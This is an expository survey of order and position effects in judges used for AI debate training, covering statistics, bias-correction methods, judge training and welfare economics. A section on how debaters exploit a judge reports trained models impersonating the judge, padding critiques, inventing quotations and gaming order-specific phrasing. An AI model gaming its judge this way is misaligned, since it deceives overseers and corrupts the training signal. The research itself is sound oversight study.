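To show how much this matters, the table gives the standard deviation of Alice's reward with eight votes in two example debates. One uses the win rates from the detective stories, 63% and 41%, and the other uses those of the small judge model Gemma, 94.8% and 29.3%. These rates are averages over many debates, so they only illustrate what a single debate might look like.

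| Order gap | One random order for all eight votes | A random order for each vote | Four votes in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 65.5 points | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 100 points | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |

For the 22-point gap, balancing the orders lowers the variance by only 5% compared with drawing a random order for each vote. For Gemma's gap, it lowers the variance by 46%, so matching that variance with random orders would take nearly twice as many votes. The worst mistake is to draw one order and use it for every vote. With Gemma, eight votes in a single order give a noisier reward than two votes in opposite orders, which would give a reward with a standard deviation of 0.25.

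A fixed budget can buy either more verdicts per debate or more debates. For $90,000, people could judge 10,000 debates in both orders, or 20,000 debates once each in a random order. Both give an unbiased estimate of the average win rate. Judging in both orders is more precise only if the average of d², where d is half the gap between the two orders, is larger than the variance across debates of m, a debate's average win rate over both orders. If every debate had a 22-point gap, the standard deviation of m would have to be below 11 points. Questions about values probably differ by more than that, so the money would be better spent on new debates. With Gemma's gap, the threshold is about 33 points, and judging in both orders is probably worthwhile.

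This comparison assumes that generating a debate costs much less than judging it, which is reasonable when people are the judges. It also applies only to the average, because the swap-consistent target needs both orders for every debate it scores and so can't use the cheaper design.

The evidence since 2024 supports deciding separately for each judge whether to use both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, recommends using both, but in its results small judge models had much to gain from balancing the orders and Claude Sonnet 4 had little. Khan and colleagues found that position had only a small effect on human judges who read debates on 47 reading-comprehension questions, and a larger effect on people who answered without a debate. Their debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which isn't possible for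 claims about the relative importance of clean air and short journeys.

### When two people disagree

People remember a debate they have already judged, so researchers have to show the two orders to different people. Khan and colleagues went further and used only questions and stories that no human judge had seen before, which left 200 questions.

But people also disagree for reasons other than order. Suppose 70% of residents would pick the ban after reading a certain debate, whichever side came first. Two residents chosen at random would pick different winners with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the residents in each pair read the debate in opposite orders, the swap-consistent target would discard 42% of pairs for order dependence, even though order affected no one.

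One of two ways to tell the difference is to compare pairs of people who read opposite orders with pairs who read the same order. Opposite-order pairs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m) + 2d², and same-order pairs, averaged over the two orders, with probability 2m(1 − m) − 2d². The excess is 4d², the square of the order gap. In the running example, with win rates of 70% and 40%, opposite-order pairs disagree 54% of the time and same-order pairs 45%, an excess of nine points, or 0.3². Small effects are hard to find this way, since a 10-point order gap produces only one extra point of disagreement.

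Looking at the direction of the disagreements is more efficient. When two people who read opposite orders disagree, either both picked the side they saw first or both picked the side they saw second. If order has no effect, the two cases are equally common, at 21% each when the win rate is 70%. In the running example, both people pick the first side 42% of the time and the second side 12% of the time. The 30-point difference equals the order gap.

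This comparison works for a set of debates but not for a single pair of verdicts. If Anna reads the argument for the ban first and picks the ban, and Ben reads the argument for the cars first and picks the cars, nobody can know whether the order influenced them or they want different things. The comparison also measures only the net effect of order. If half the population favoured the side they read first and the other half favoured the side they read second, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common even though order affected everyone.

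### Separating noise from order in judge models

A researcher can collect many votes from a judge model in each order. Differences among votes within one order can only come from randomness in the model's output. If the win rates in the two orders differ by more than that randomness can explain, there is an order effect.

Detecting an order effect in a single debate takes many votes. If an evenly divided judge gives ten votes in each order, the two observed win rates will differ by about 18 points on average even when order has no effect. In the car debate, the true gap is 30 points, and its estimate has a standard error of 21 points with ten votes in each order and about 9 points with 50. Estimating the average gap across many debates takes far fewer votes per debate, because the noise averages out.

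Some judges are much more random than others. Shaik and colleagues' small models always gave the same verdict when the order stayed the same. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times, and found that on average 13.6% of the votes went against the judge's own majority. On more than a quarter of the questions, over 20% of the votes were in the minority, while on about a third the votes were unanimous. To match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time, a judge needed 11 votes on average, and 15 on the less stable questions.

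These figures don't cleanly separate noise from order effects. Yagubyan randomised which answer came first, so a deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would split its votes about evenly and look extremely noisy. The paper's measure of position bias also treats answer A as the one shown first, which is hard to reconcile with random placement. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but it might have preferred the content of those answers. Recording the order of every vote and reporting the win rates for the two orders separately would have settled both points.

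Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model picks its most probable output, reduced the inconsistency in Yagubyan's tests but did not eliminate it, and the setting doesn't address order effects.

High confidence doesn't rule out an order effect either. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever a swap changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower in those cases, but it stayed above 98% in a quarter of the reversals they counted.

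### Estimating the pull from a few reversed copies

If a judge's pull towards the first position is the same in every debate, reversing a sample of them is enough to estimate it.

Researchers can estimate the pull of going first, b, by counting flips. In the log-odds model, with independent verdicts, flips towards the first side outnumber flips towards the second by a factor of e^(2b), however strong the two cases are. Suppose researchers reverse 500 of 10,000 debates and 200 of them flip, 150 towards the first side and 50 towards the second. The estimated pull is half the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.55, with a standard error of 0.08. If the judge gives Alice an 85% chance in a debate where she goes first, subtracting the pull from the log-odds lowers this to 77%.

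If human verdicts cost what they did in the detective study, this design would cost $47,250 instead of $90,000. But a person gives a single verdict rather than a probability, so the correction would apply to win rates over groups of debates, not to individual rewards.

*DIAL*, published in September 2026, shows exactly when a set of comparisons can separate the pull from the strengths of the cases. The comparisons must connect all the items and include at least one closed loop around which the position effects do not cancel. The shortest such loop is one pair shown in both orders, but a longer loop needs no reversed pair. For example, if the judge sees the ban before the congestion charge, the charge before no change, and no change before the ban, adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves 3b. The method fails if the ban's side appears first in every debate, because a pull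 towards the first position would then be indistinguishable from a stronger case for banning cars.

The DIAL researchers tested this on three collections of human preferences between chatbots, using five order-sensitive judge models. With only 5% of the comparisons reversed, the method predicted held-out human preferences about as well as with balanced orders, while a method that ignored order did much worse. The DIAL method also remained stable when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. They released more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judge models in both orders.

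The 5% figure may not carry over to debate. Those tests compared between five and 20 chatbots, each of which appeared in many comparisons, so there were many loops. Alice's speeches about the car ban appear in only one debate, so the reversed copies would have to supply almost all the information about the pull, and the strength of each case would have to be estimated from that debate's votes alone.

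The assumption of a constant pull is also strong, because order may influence a judge more when a question is difficult or the speeches are long. Researchers can check this by reversing some debates on every topic and comparing the estimates, but each comparison needs its own sample of reversed debates. If the pull varies from debate to debate, reversing all of them is safer.

*BayesJudge*, from October 2026, extends the model to ties and to differences between human raters. For each comparison it estimates the probabilities of a win for either side and of a tie, and updates them as new verdicts arrive. It shows that forced choices can't reveal how often judges see a tie. If 60% of forced verdicts favour the ban, there may be no ties, or 30% of judges may prefer the ban, 20% may prefer the cars and half may see no difference. Offering "equal" as an answer helps to distinguish these cases,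 but reversing the order doesn't.

On 1,000 artificial comparisons with known biases, the method recovered both the human raters' biases and the judge models' position biases. On real summaries, it found different patterns for experts and crowdworkers without labels showing which raters belonged to which group.

Its model of raters suits questions with a shared answer better than value questions. In the model, each rater's tendencies to misreport the underlying verdict are the same for every item. Suppose a delivery driver votes against every restriction on traffic. That side is labelled A in some debates and B in others, so the driver's votes would follow no fixed pattern in the labels. The model would treat them largely as errors, although they express a consistent view about what the city should do.

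*DIAL* and *BayesJudge* both treat position effects as a fault of judge models and assume that human verdicts have none. Before using either method to learn from human verdicts on debates, a researcher would have to add a position effect for human raters and reverse the order in enough of the human-judged debates to estimate it.

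## Training judges and debaters on these targets

Judging every debate in both orders corrects the verdicts but does not change the judge. Researchers can instead train a judge model to be less sensitive to order, then have it read each debate only once. They have tried three training methods. One averages the training labels over several orders, another penalises the judge for scoring the same material differently in different orders, and a third rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders. The experiments used documents and chatbot answers, not debates, but the same methods could work for a debate judge.

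### Averaged labels and a penalty for disagreement

Frohmann and colleagues compared averaged labels with a disagreement penalty. A teacher model scored sets of documents or responses, and a student model learned to reproduce the scores. The teacher was usually an untrained copy of the student, so the student could not improve by copying a better model.

For the averaged labels, the teacher scored each set in ten shuffled orders and the student learned the averages. For the penalty, the teacher scored each set once, and the student read it in N different orders. The student's loss was

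L = mean_d (s₁(d) − y(d))² + λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ mean_d (sᵢ(d) − s̄(d))²

Here d is one item in the set, y(d) is the teacher's score for it, sᵢ(d) is the student's score in the i-th order, and s̄(d) is the student's average over the N orders. The first term keeps the student's scores close to the teacher's. The second is the variance of the student's scores across orders, and λ sets its weight. Frohmann and colleagues used two orders and report that without the first term, the student learns to give consistent scores unrelated to relevance.

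In the car debate, suppose the label for the ban is 0.7 when the judge reads the ban first and 0.4 when the judge reads it second, and the two orders are labeled equally often. With the penalty, the loss is smallest when the gap between the judge's two scores is 0.3/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, the scores are 0.625 and 0.475. Their average is 0.55 whatever λ is, and training on averaged labels would give 0.55 in both orders. Both methods therefore train the judge toward the order-averaged target, including any fault in it, such as a bias toward padding.

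The penalty gave more stable results on all three of the tasks that Frohmann and colleagues tried:

| Training | Overlap of the documents kept in two orders | Answers that change with the order | Preference pairs that change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Labels from one order | 0.66 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Labels averaged over ten orders | 0.74 | 14.9% | 72.4% |
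| Disagreement penalty | 0.84 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

A preference pair here consists of the preferred and rejected responses that would be used to train another model, based on the scores. The trained models produced rankings of nearly equal quality. The penalty needed a tenth as many teacher scores, but reading each set twice roughly doubled the computation per training step. With 1,000 labelled queries, the penalty gave more stable scores than averaged labels did with 30,000.

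The task in the last column is the closest to judging a debate, and there the order still changed two pairs in three. Averaging ten orders from the untrained model worked slightly better than using a single order from the trained model, with 63.6% of pairs changing and a slightly better top choice. So for comparing responses, training has reduced the need for reordered copies but has not removed it.

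Frohmann and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the student on shuffled copies that all had the same single teacher score, with no penalty. It was about as stable as averaging ten sets of labels. This suggests a way to learn from human verdicts with only one reader per debate, which is useful because people cannot easily judge the same debate twice. Each person reads a debate in one random order. The judge model then learns to predict the verdict from a transcript whose order is set by a separate coin toss. The transcript's order gives no information about which side the person read first, so with a squared-error loss the model's best prediction for the car ban is 0.55 in either order. Learning this would take verdicts on many debates.

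### Rewarding a judge for being right in both orders

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judge models by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, each built so that one answer was better. For mathematics problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. For open-ended requests, a model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse answer to the original. The usual reward was 1 for each correct verdict. An alternative gave 1 only if the judge was correct with the answers shown in both orders.

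The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be right. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders | Right among surviving verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 54% |
| Reward for each correct verdict | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 62% |
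| Reward only for both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 62% |

The stricter reward made the judge more stable but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Flips fell by 8.1 percentage points. Pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points and pairs it got wrong in both orders rose by 3.3, which is close to how its other stable verdicts divided. Accuracy averaged over the two orders went from 58.8% to 58.3%. Someone who looked only at the first column would have wrongly concluded that the judge had become more accurate.

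Showing the judge both orders of each pair during training was not enough by itself to stop its verdicts from depending on order. With the ordinary reward, a judge that saw each pair in one random order flipped on 36.7% of pairs, almost exactly as often as one that saw both orders.

The results are less clear on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs. The stricter reward lowered flips only from 27.7% to 26.0%. Accuracy among verdicts that did not flip rose from 58% to 61%, which could easily be due to chance. Before the change, the judge was 11.7 points more accurate when it read the pairs in one order than in the other. Afterwards, it was 12.3 points more accurate in the opposite order. The position preference seems to have reversed without shrinking.

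*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits the judge's reward into two parts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. The judge gives several verdicts on each pair in each order. Each verdict gets +1 if it matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't, plus another +1 or −1 depending on whether it agrees with a partner verdict from the other order.

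They also compared each verdict's reward with the average across both orders, instead of the average within one order. This matters when a judge is always right in one order and always wrong in the other. All verdicts within an order then earn the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from comparing them. Comparing across both orders reinforces the right verdicts and discourages the wrong ones.

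With both changes, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same verdict in both orders on 88.0% of MT-Bench comparisons, up from 80.6% with ordinary GRPO. About 81% of those consistent verdicts were right with either training method. On RewardBench, consistency rose from 76.9% to 82.7%, but accuracy among consistent verdicts fell from 80% to 75%. On PreferenceBench, consistency and accuracy among consistent verdicts each rose by about two points. Adding only the reward for agreement changed overall accuracy by half a point or less on all four judging benchmarks, so the larger accuracy gains cannot have come from that reward alone.

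Training against one kind of change may not protect a judge against another. In this experiment, training always moved the labels A and B together with the positions. On PreferenceBench, the trained judge was consistent on 87.2% of pairs when both moved together, but on only 66.9% when the positions changed and the labels stayed with their answers, and on 62.8% when only the labels changed. By contrast, Frohmann and colleagues found that their penalty also made scores steadier when they replaced some of the documents, a change not used in training. Still, training a judge to ignore order may not teach it to ignore the wording of the question, so wording needs its own training data and test.

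### What remains without an answer key

Nobody can compute the J1 reward for the car ban, because nobody can say which verdict is right. Researchers could still build artificial pairs, for example by having Bob answer a question about parking fees instead. A judge trained on them would learn to notice that Bob had answered the wrong question, but not how to weigh cleaner air against longer journeys.

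Human verdicts could take the place of the key, but the choice of reward then matters a great deal. Imagine that 55% of people back the ban after reading the debate, and that the judge model backs it with probability q, independently in each order. If the judge earns 1 only for matching one person's verdict in both orders, its expected reward is

0.55·q² + 0.45·(1 − q)²

The expected reward is 0.55 if the judge always backs the ban, 0.45 if it never does, and about 0.26 if it backs the ban 55% of the time. The best policy is therefore to back the ban every time, even though only a narrow majority favors it. A squared-error loss would have taught the judge to report 0.55.

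Training can also drop the reward for correctness and keep only the reward for agreement between orders, which needs no answer key. But any fixed rule about content then earns the maximum reward, including "pick the longer speech" and "always restrict traffic". The reward also penalizes indecision. Under the ±1 scheme of Zheng and colleagues, a judge's expected reward for agreement is (2·p1 − 1)(2·p2 − 1). A judge who is undecided about cars and votes at random in both orders earns 0 on average, while one who always gives the same answer earns 1.

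In the car debate, with p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.4, the expected reward is −0.08. If training raises this reward by adjusting the log-odds in the two orders separately, both probabilities end up at 1, because the ban starts with the higher average probability. Training therefore makes a judge who leaned slightly towards the ban certain of it, even though the judge has learned nothing new about cars.

The disagreement penalty avoids this problem because it applies to the judge's scores rather than to sampled votes. If a judge gives the ban 0.55 in both orders, the penalty is zero and does not push the judge to become more certain. For value questions, combining this penalty with a squared-error loss on human verdicts therefore looks like the safest of these methods. A judge trained this way would still reproduce any errors shared by the people who gave the verdicts.

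### Scoring each side alone

A judge that reads one answer at a time can't have an order effect. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs. It gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 and received a reward when the better answer got the higher score. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and scored both answers equally in 9.4%. The best judge that compared answers side by side was right in both orders on only 43.9% of pairs.

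Most of that advantage comes from counting undecided pairs differently in the two percentages. If ties and flips both get half credit, the judge that scores each answer separately gets 58.5% and the one that compares them gets 58.3%. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% and 72.2%. Scoring answers separately left fewer pairs undecided, but the judge was no better at telling which answer was right.

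This method would also have a drawback in debates that it doesn't have with chatbot answers. Suppose Alice says that delivery vans can use the side streets, and Bob replies that the side streets are too narrow. If the judge scores each side's speeches alone, Bob's reply may raise his own score but cannot lower Alice's. Alice then isn't penalized for a claim that Bob refutes, and debaters lose most of their incentive to expose each other's mistakes. The judge could read the whole transcript before scoring both sides, but then it would again have to read one side first.

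### Training a model on one order or both

Judges matter because other models learn from their verdicts. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use both candidate targets to train a model to write better responses. Their judge gets a list of criteria written for the request, then compares two responses. When they train by reinforcement learning, the reward is the average of the judge's verdicts with the responses in each order. When they train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, they keep a pair only if the verdict is the same in both orders. This division makes sense because reinforcement learning can use a reward of one half, but a preference pair needs a winner.

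The clearest evidence that the choice affects the trained model comes from image generation. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (November 2026) had an image generator produce eight images for each prompt and a judge model compare them in pairs. It kept the judge fixed, varied how the judge's answers were turned into a reward, and measured how often HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences, scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's.

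| Reward | Comparisons per eight images | Win rate after 200 steps | Win rate after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Both orders, half a point each for a flip | 56 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Both orders, log-odds added together | 56 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

After 200 steps, the one-order reward trailed the reward from summed log-odds by 3.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.5). With more training runs, the estimated gap was 3.4 points. The one-order reward still trailed with equal computing time. Human raters preferred the images trained on summed log-odds 54.6% of the time, a small but probably real lead.

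Averaging the two votes, so that a flip counts as half a point, accounted for only 0.6 points of this gain in win rate. Summing the log-odds instead added the other 3.2 points, although the difference between the two methods could still be due to chance. Summing may work better because when the advantage of going first outweighs the difference between two images, the votes flip and the pair becomes a tie, whereas the summed log-odds still show which image the judge thinks is better. In the researchers' tests on close pairs, the judge's two answers conflicted 45% of the time.

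The one-order version also had an avoidable flaw. It always showed the earlier of two images first, and the image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. As a result, the first of the eight images averaged 0.625 and the last 0.376, although an image's place in the sequence was unrelated to its quality. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the weaker training but have not shown this.

Debate training can avoid some of that noise because it compares several speeches that Alice might give at the same point, and the judge can see the options in the same order for all of them. Suppose two speeches have strengths s = 1 and s = 0.6, and the pull is b = 2. If the judge sees the ban first in both cases, Alice wins 95% of the time with the stronger speech and 93% with the weaker. If the judge sees the ban second, she wins 27% and 20%. The stronger speech comes out ahead either way, though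 by less than the 8 or 9 points it would have without the pull. But mixing the orders can reverse the ranking. If the judge sees the ban first with the weaker speech and second with the stronger one, the weaker speech scores 0.93 and the stronger one 0.27. So even if each debate is judged in only one order, that order should be the same for every speech in the comparison.

### How debaters exploit a judge

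Training changes the debaters' speeches as well as the rewards. A judge that did well on ordinary debates will start to receive speeches that earlier verdicts have shaped.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from an August 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Alice first trained alone against the judge model, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. When Bob trained alongside her as a critic, she did not start doing this, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the reference answers for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Using the reference answers as the reward gave 77.3%.

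Bob also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In early runs his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit, which they set between 50 and 150 words. The limit leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default, unless researchers restrict them.

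Averaging over orders would not have prevented any of this, because a long critique is just as long wherever the judge reads it. Kenton and colleagues also could not have reversed the roles, since a critique has to follow the solution. In the main experiment Bob had the last word, and there was no reversed order to cancel any advantage that gave him. The eight votes behind each reward all came from the same order, so the experiment supports debate training but doesn't test either of the order-invariant targets. Early runs that allowed a draw did no better than training Alice alone, which is a reason for caution about allowing ties.

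With a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge and raised Alice's accuracy, but her replies also became full of capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the starting model, which led Wells and colleagues to limit how long it could reason.

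How far a model can exploit its judge seems to depend on how well the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems against eight judge models. There was no opponent, and the judge saw one solution at a time. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller solver's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, judges that were better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones at the start tended to accept fewer errors eventually (rank correlation −0.69).

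Wang describes the solvers as exploiting errors that the judge would have made from the beginning. This is a reason to worry about the J1 result, in which the stricter reward raised the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders from 24.1% to 27.4%. Under both averaging and the swap-consistent rule, a debater gets half a point from a verdict that flips with the order, but a full point from an error that the judge makes in both orders. A more stable judge with the same discernment could therefore be easier to exploit in this way, although nobody has tested this in a debate.

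Using several different judges may help more than using one judge twice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. Two readings by the same model share its bias toward longer arguments, while a second model might not have that bias. On value questions, though, a more diverse jury also has more diverse values. Adding a judge who cares more about shop owners than about asthma changes what the debaters learn to argue for, as well as which tricks work.

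### What a debater gains from a trick

The order-averaged target gives each side each slot equally often, so it doesn't reward a debater for getting the better slot. It still rewards tricks that work in both slots, such as the jargon and padding that swayed people in the detective-story debates.

It can even make such tricks more effective if researchers also make the judge less sensitive to order. Suppose the two cases on the car ban are equally strong, and Alice finds a trick that adds 1 to her log-odds in either position. With a pull of 2, the trick raises her averaged win rate by 11 points. Once training has removed the pull, it raises her win rate by 23 points. A sound argument of the same strength gains just as much, so a more stable judge strengthens the training signal for both. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the judge responds more to sound arguments or to tricks.

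Some tricks work in only one position. "Keep this in mind when you read the other side" helps whoever goes first, and "you have now heard everything the ban's supporters can offer" helps whoever goes last. Suppose each phrase raises a side's win rate by 20 points in the right position and lowers it by 20 in the wrong one. If Alice writes one speech that the judge will read in both positions, neither phrase helps her on average. If she knows her position when she writes, she can use the phrase that fits and raise her average win rate by 20 points.

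Averaging therefore protects against these tricks only if the debaters don't know whether the judge will see their arguments first or second. Simultaneous debate can hide the order from them, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In sequential debate a speaker always knows whether it goes first. Reversing the speaking order and averaging the two results gives both sides the same opportunities, but each debater can still learn one set of tricks for opening and another for closing.

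Scoring flipped verdicts as ties gives debaters the same incentives as averaging over both orders. Rewarding only wins in both orders changes those incentives slightly. Suppose a debater wins half the time in each order, with independent verdicts. One trick raises the win rate by 20 percentage points in both positions, and another raises it by 40 points in only one. Both raise the average by 20 points. But the first raises the chance of winning in both orders from 25% to 49%, while the second raises it only to 45%. The stricter rule therefore favours whatever works in both positions, which includes sound arguments but also length, flattery and invented evidence.

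Researchers can't tell from the reward which of these the debaters are learning. Alice and Bob usually share one model and their rewards add up to one, so the average stays at one half however much both rely on tricks. Kenton and colleagues note that the win rate can stay steady while both players change, and they pitted debaters against earlier and later versions of their opponents to see who was still improving. On a value question, researchers could do the same and also judge a sample of debates in both orders throughout training. A rising order gap would suggest that the debaters had found a way to exploit position. A falling gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the arguments now matter more than their order, or that one side has found a trick that works on the judge in either position.

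## What frame-dependent choices reveal about preferences

Economists have faced the same problem. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study an American health care and insurance firm that changed how new staff joined its pension plan. 49% of employees took part when they had to sign up, and 86% did when the firm enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. The options were the same both times, so at least one of these percentages must be wrong as a measure of how many employees wanted the pension. Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, but that doesn't work when the choice changes with the default.

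Economists count order as a type of frame, along with defaults and wording. Their term "frame" therefore covers any difference between two presentations of the same debate.

### Using only the choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes relying only on choices that don't contradict each other. It describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is a condition, such as the default, that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone evaluating the outcome. Option x counts as better than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the condition.

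If a resident picks the car ban in every presentation, the ban is better for that resident. If the resident picks the other outcome in even one presentation, neither outcome ranks above the other. With two possible answers, P* is the swap-consistent target extended from two orders to a list of presentations.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so it can't rank a above b, b above c and c above a. Anything a person chooses under some admissible condition also counts as one of their best options under P*. Every other ranking with this property leaves more pairs unranked.

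P* can still leave many pairs unranked, and an unranked pair is not a tie. Suppose a resident's verdict between keeping cars and a ban flips with the order, and so does their verdict between keeping cars and a ban with free bus passes. But they always prefer the ban with passes to the ban without them. If a flip meant a tie, both bans would be as good as keeping cars, and so as good as each other, which contradicts the resident's preference for the passes. Giving each side half a point for a flip therefore assumes a tie that the verdicts don't establish.

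*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) traces this way of studying frames to Salant and Rubinstein (2008), who also treated a choice as depending on both the options and a frame. According to Bernheim and Rangel, Salant and Rubinstein's ranking uses only choices between two options, whereas P* also uses choices from longer lists. If a resident always picks the ban over a congestion charge, but picks the charge when "no change" is also an option, Salant and Rubinstein's rule ranks the ban above the charge, while P* leaves them unranked. The two rules agree when a debate has only two answers.

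Other cautious methods can also leave most pairs unranked. Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, tested four models in which people shortlist some options and then pick their favourite from the shortlist. Assuming ordinary rational choice, their experimental data ranked an average of 28 out of 45 pairs. Under the best of the four shortlisting models, the data ranked one pair. Adding the modest assumption that every shortlist has at least two options raised this to about a fifth of the 45.

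### Who decides which frames count

P* depends on which conditions are admissible. Adding a condition can remove a comparison but never create one, so a single loaded wording can leave the ban and its alternative unranked. Removing conditions can create comparisons, and someone who removes enough of them can get a ranking from almost any set of verdicts.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the conditions of a choice from the features of the options by asking whether something would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so colour is a feature of the car. By the same test, an exemption for residents is a feature of a car ban, while the order in which a resident read the speeches is a condition of the choice. They accept that analysts may draw the line in different places.

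They would also exclude choices made by people who misunderstood the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing the options described, but y after getting part of the description in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide to their preferences. Similarly, a researcher could drop a verdict if a quiz showed that the judge had missed one of Bob's speeches. The researcher wouldn't need a view on cars to do this. But this rule wouldn't exclude the question about poisoning the city's children, since people can understand a loaded question.

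Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking the person which choice should count doesn't settle the matter either. The answer is another choice, made under its own conditions, and checking it would require yet another, with no obvious place to stop. The same objection applies to letting a judge approve the wordings before a debate.

They also reject following whatever the person chooses most often, both because of the problem of near-copies and because a rare frame may be the one that helps people decide well. The second reason is a serious objection to averaging over presentations. If residents understand the car question best when they see the two cases side by side, and only one presentation in ten shows them that way, an equally weighted average gives the best presentation a tenth of the weight.

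P* can also rank a pair wrongly. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, cites a proof by Masatlioglu and colleagues that P* can misidentify the preferences of people who overlook some of their options. Patel models shoppers who ignore goods above a certain price, and proves that whenever a standard model of shoppers with different tastes fits the sales data, a model in which they all have the same tastes but notice different goods fits equally well. A stable 60–40 split on cars could be similarly ambiguous, because residents may want different things, or they may want the same things and have noticed different arguments.

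### Inferring preferences from people the frame doesn't move

P* requires each person to choose in several frames. Goldin and Reck need only one choice from each person, which suits human judges.

Suppose 60% of one group choose A when it comes first, and 40% of another group choose A when it comes second. Assume that coming first can only help an option. Anyone who chooses A when it comes second would also choose it when it comes first, so 40% always choose A. Likewise, the 40% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. The remaining 20% choose whichever option comes first.

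In general, if p1 and p2 are the shares choosing an option when it comes first and second, its share among the consistent people is

p2 / (p2 + 1 − p1)

For the car ban, with p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.4, 40% of residents always back the ban, 30% always oppose it and 30% follow the order. Among the consistent residents, 57% back the ban. The order-averaged target is 55%, because it splits the 30% who follow the order equally between the sides. Discarding flips gave 61%, but that calculation treated the two verdicts as independent, whereas Goldin and Reck's calculation concerns what the same person would do in both orders.

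Goldin and Reck point out that averaging over two wordings pulls a referendum result towards 50%, which matters if the measure needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 80% back the measure under one wording and 50% under the other. The average is 65%, just short of a two-thirds majority, even though 71% of those who vote the same way under both wordings are in favour.

The method depends on four assumptions:

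| Assumption | Meaning | In the car debate |
|---|---|---|
| Frame Separability | People's preferences don't depend on the frame. | A resident wants the same outcome whichever side comes first. |
| Frame Exogeneity | The frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose. | A coin toss decides which order each resident reads. |
| Consistency Principle | People who would choose the same option in both frames prefer it. | A resident who would back the ban in both orders wants the ban. |
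| Frame Monotonicity | The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. | Going first never loses a side any resident's vote. |

Researchers can guarantee Frame Exogeneity by assigning the orders at random. Frame Separability is plausible for display order, but not for everything that might look like a frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, whose preference changes with the season. Speaking order isn't purely a frame either, because a reversed debate contains new arguments, and a resident may have good reason to respond to them.

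The Consistency Principle fails if people make the same mistake in every frame. Some employees may turn down the pension under both defaults because they give too much weight to the present. The principle also fails for a judge who always picks the longer speech.

### If order pulls people in different directions

Frame Monotonicity is probably the hardest of the four assumptions to defend, because some residents may remember the opening speech best and others the last one. Without this assumption, the 60–40 example is compatible with nobody having a stable view, since 60% might choose whatever comes first and 40% whatever comes second.

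Without the assumption, the share of consistent residents who prefer the car ban could be anywhere from 57% to 100%. Among all residents, the share is between 40% and 70% with the assumption, depending on what the people who follow the order want, and between 10% and 100% without it.

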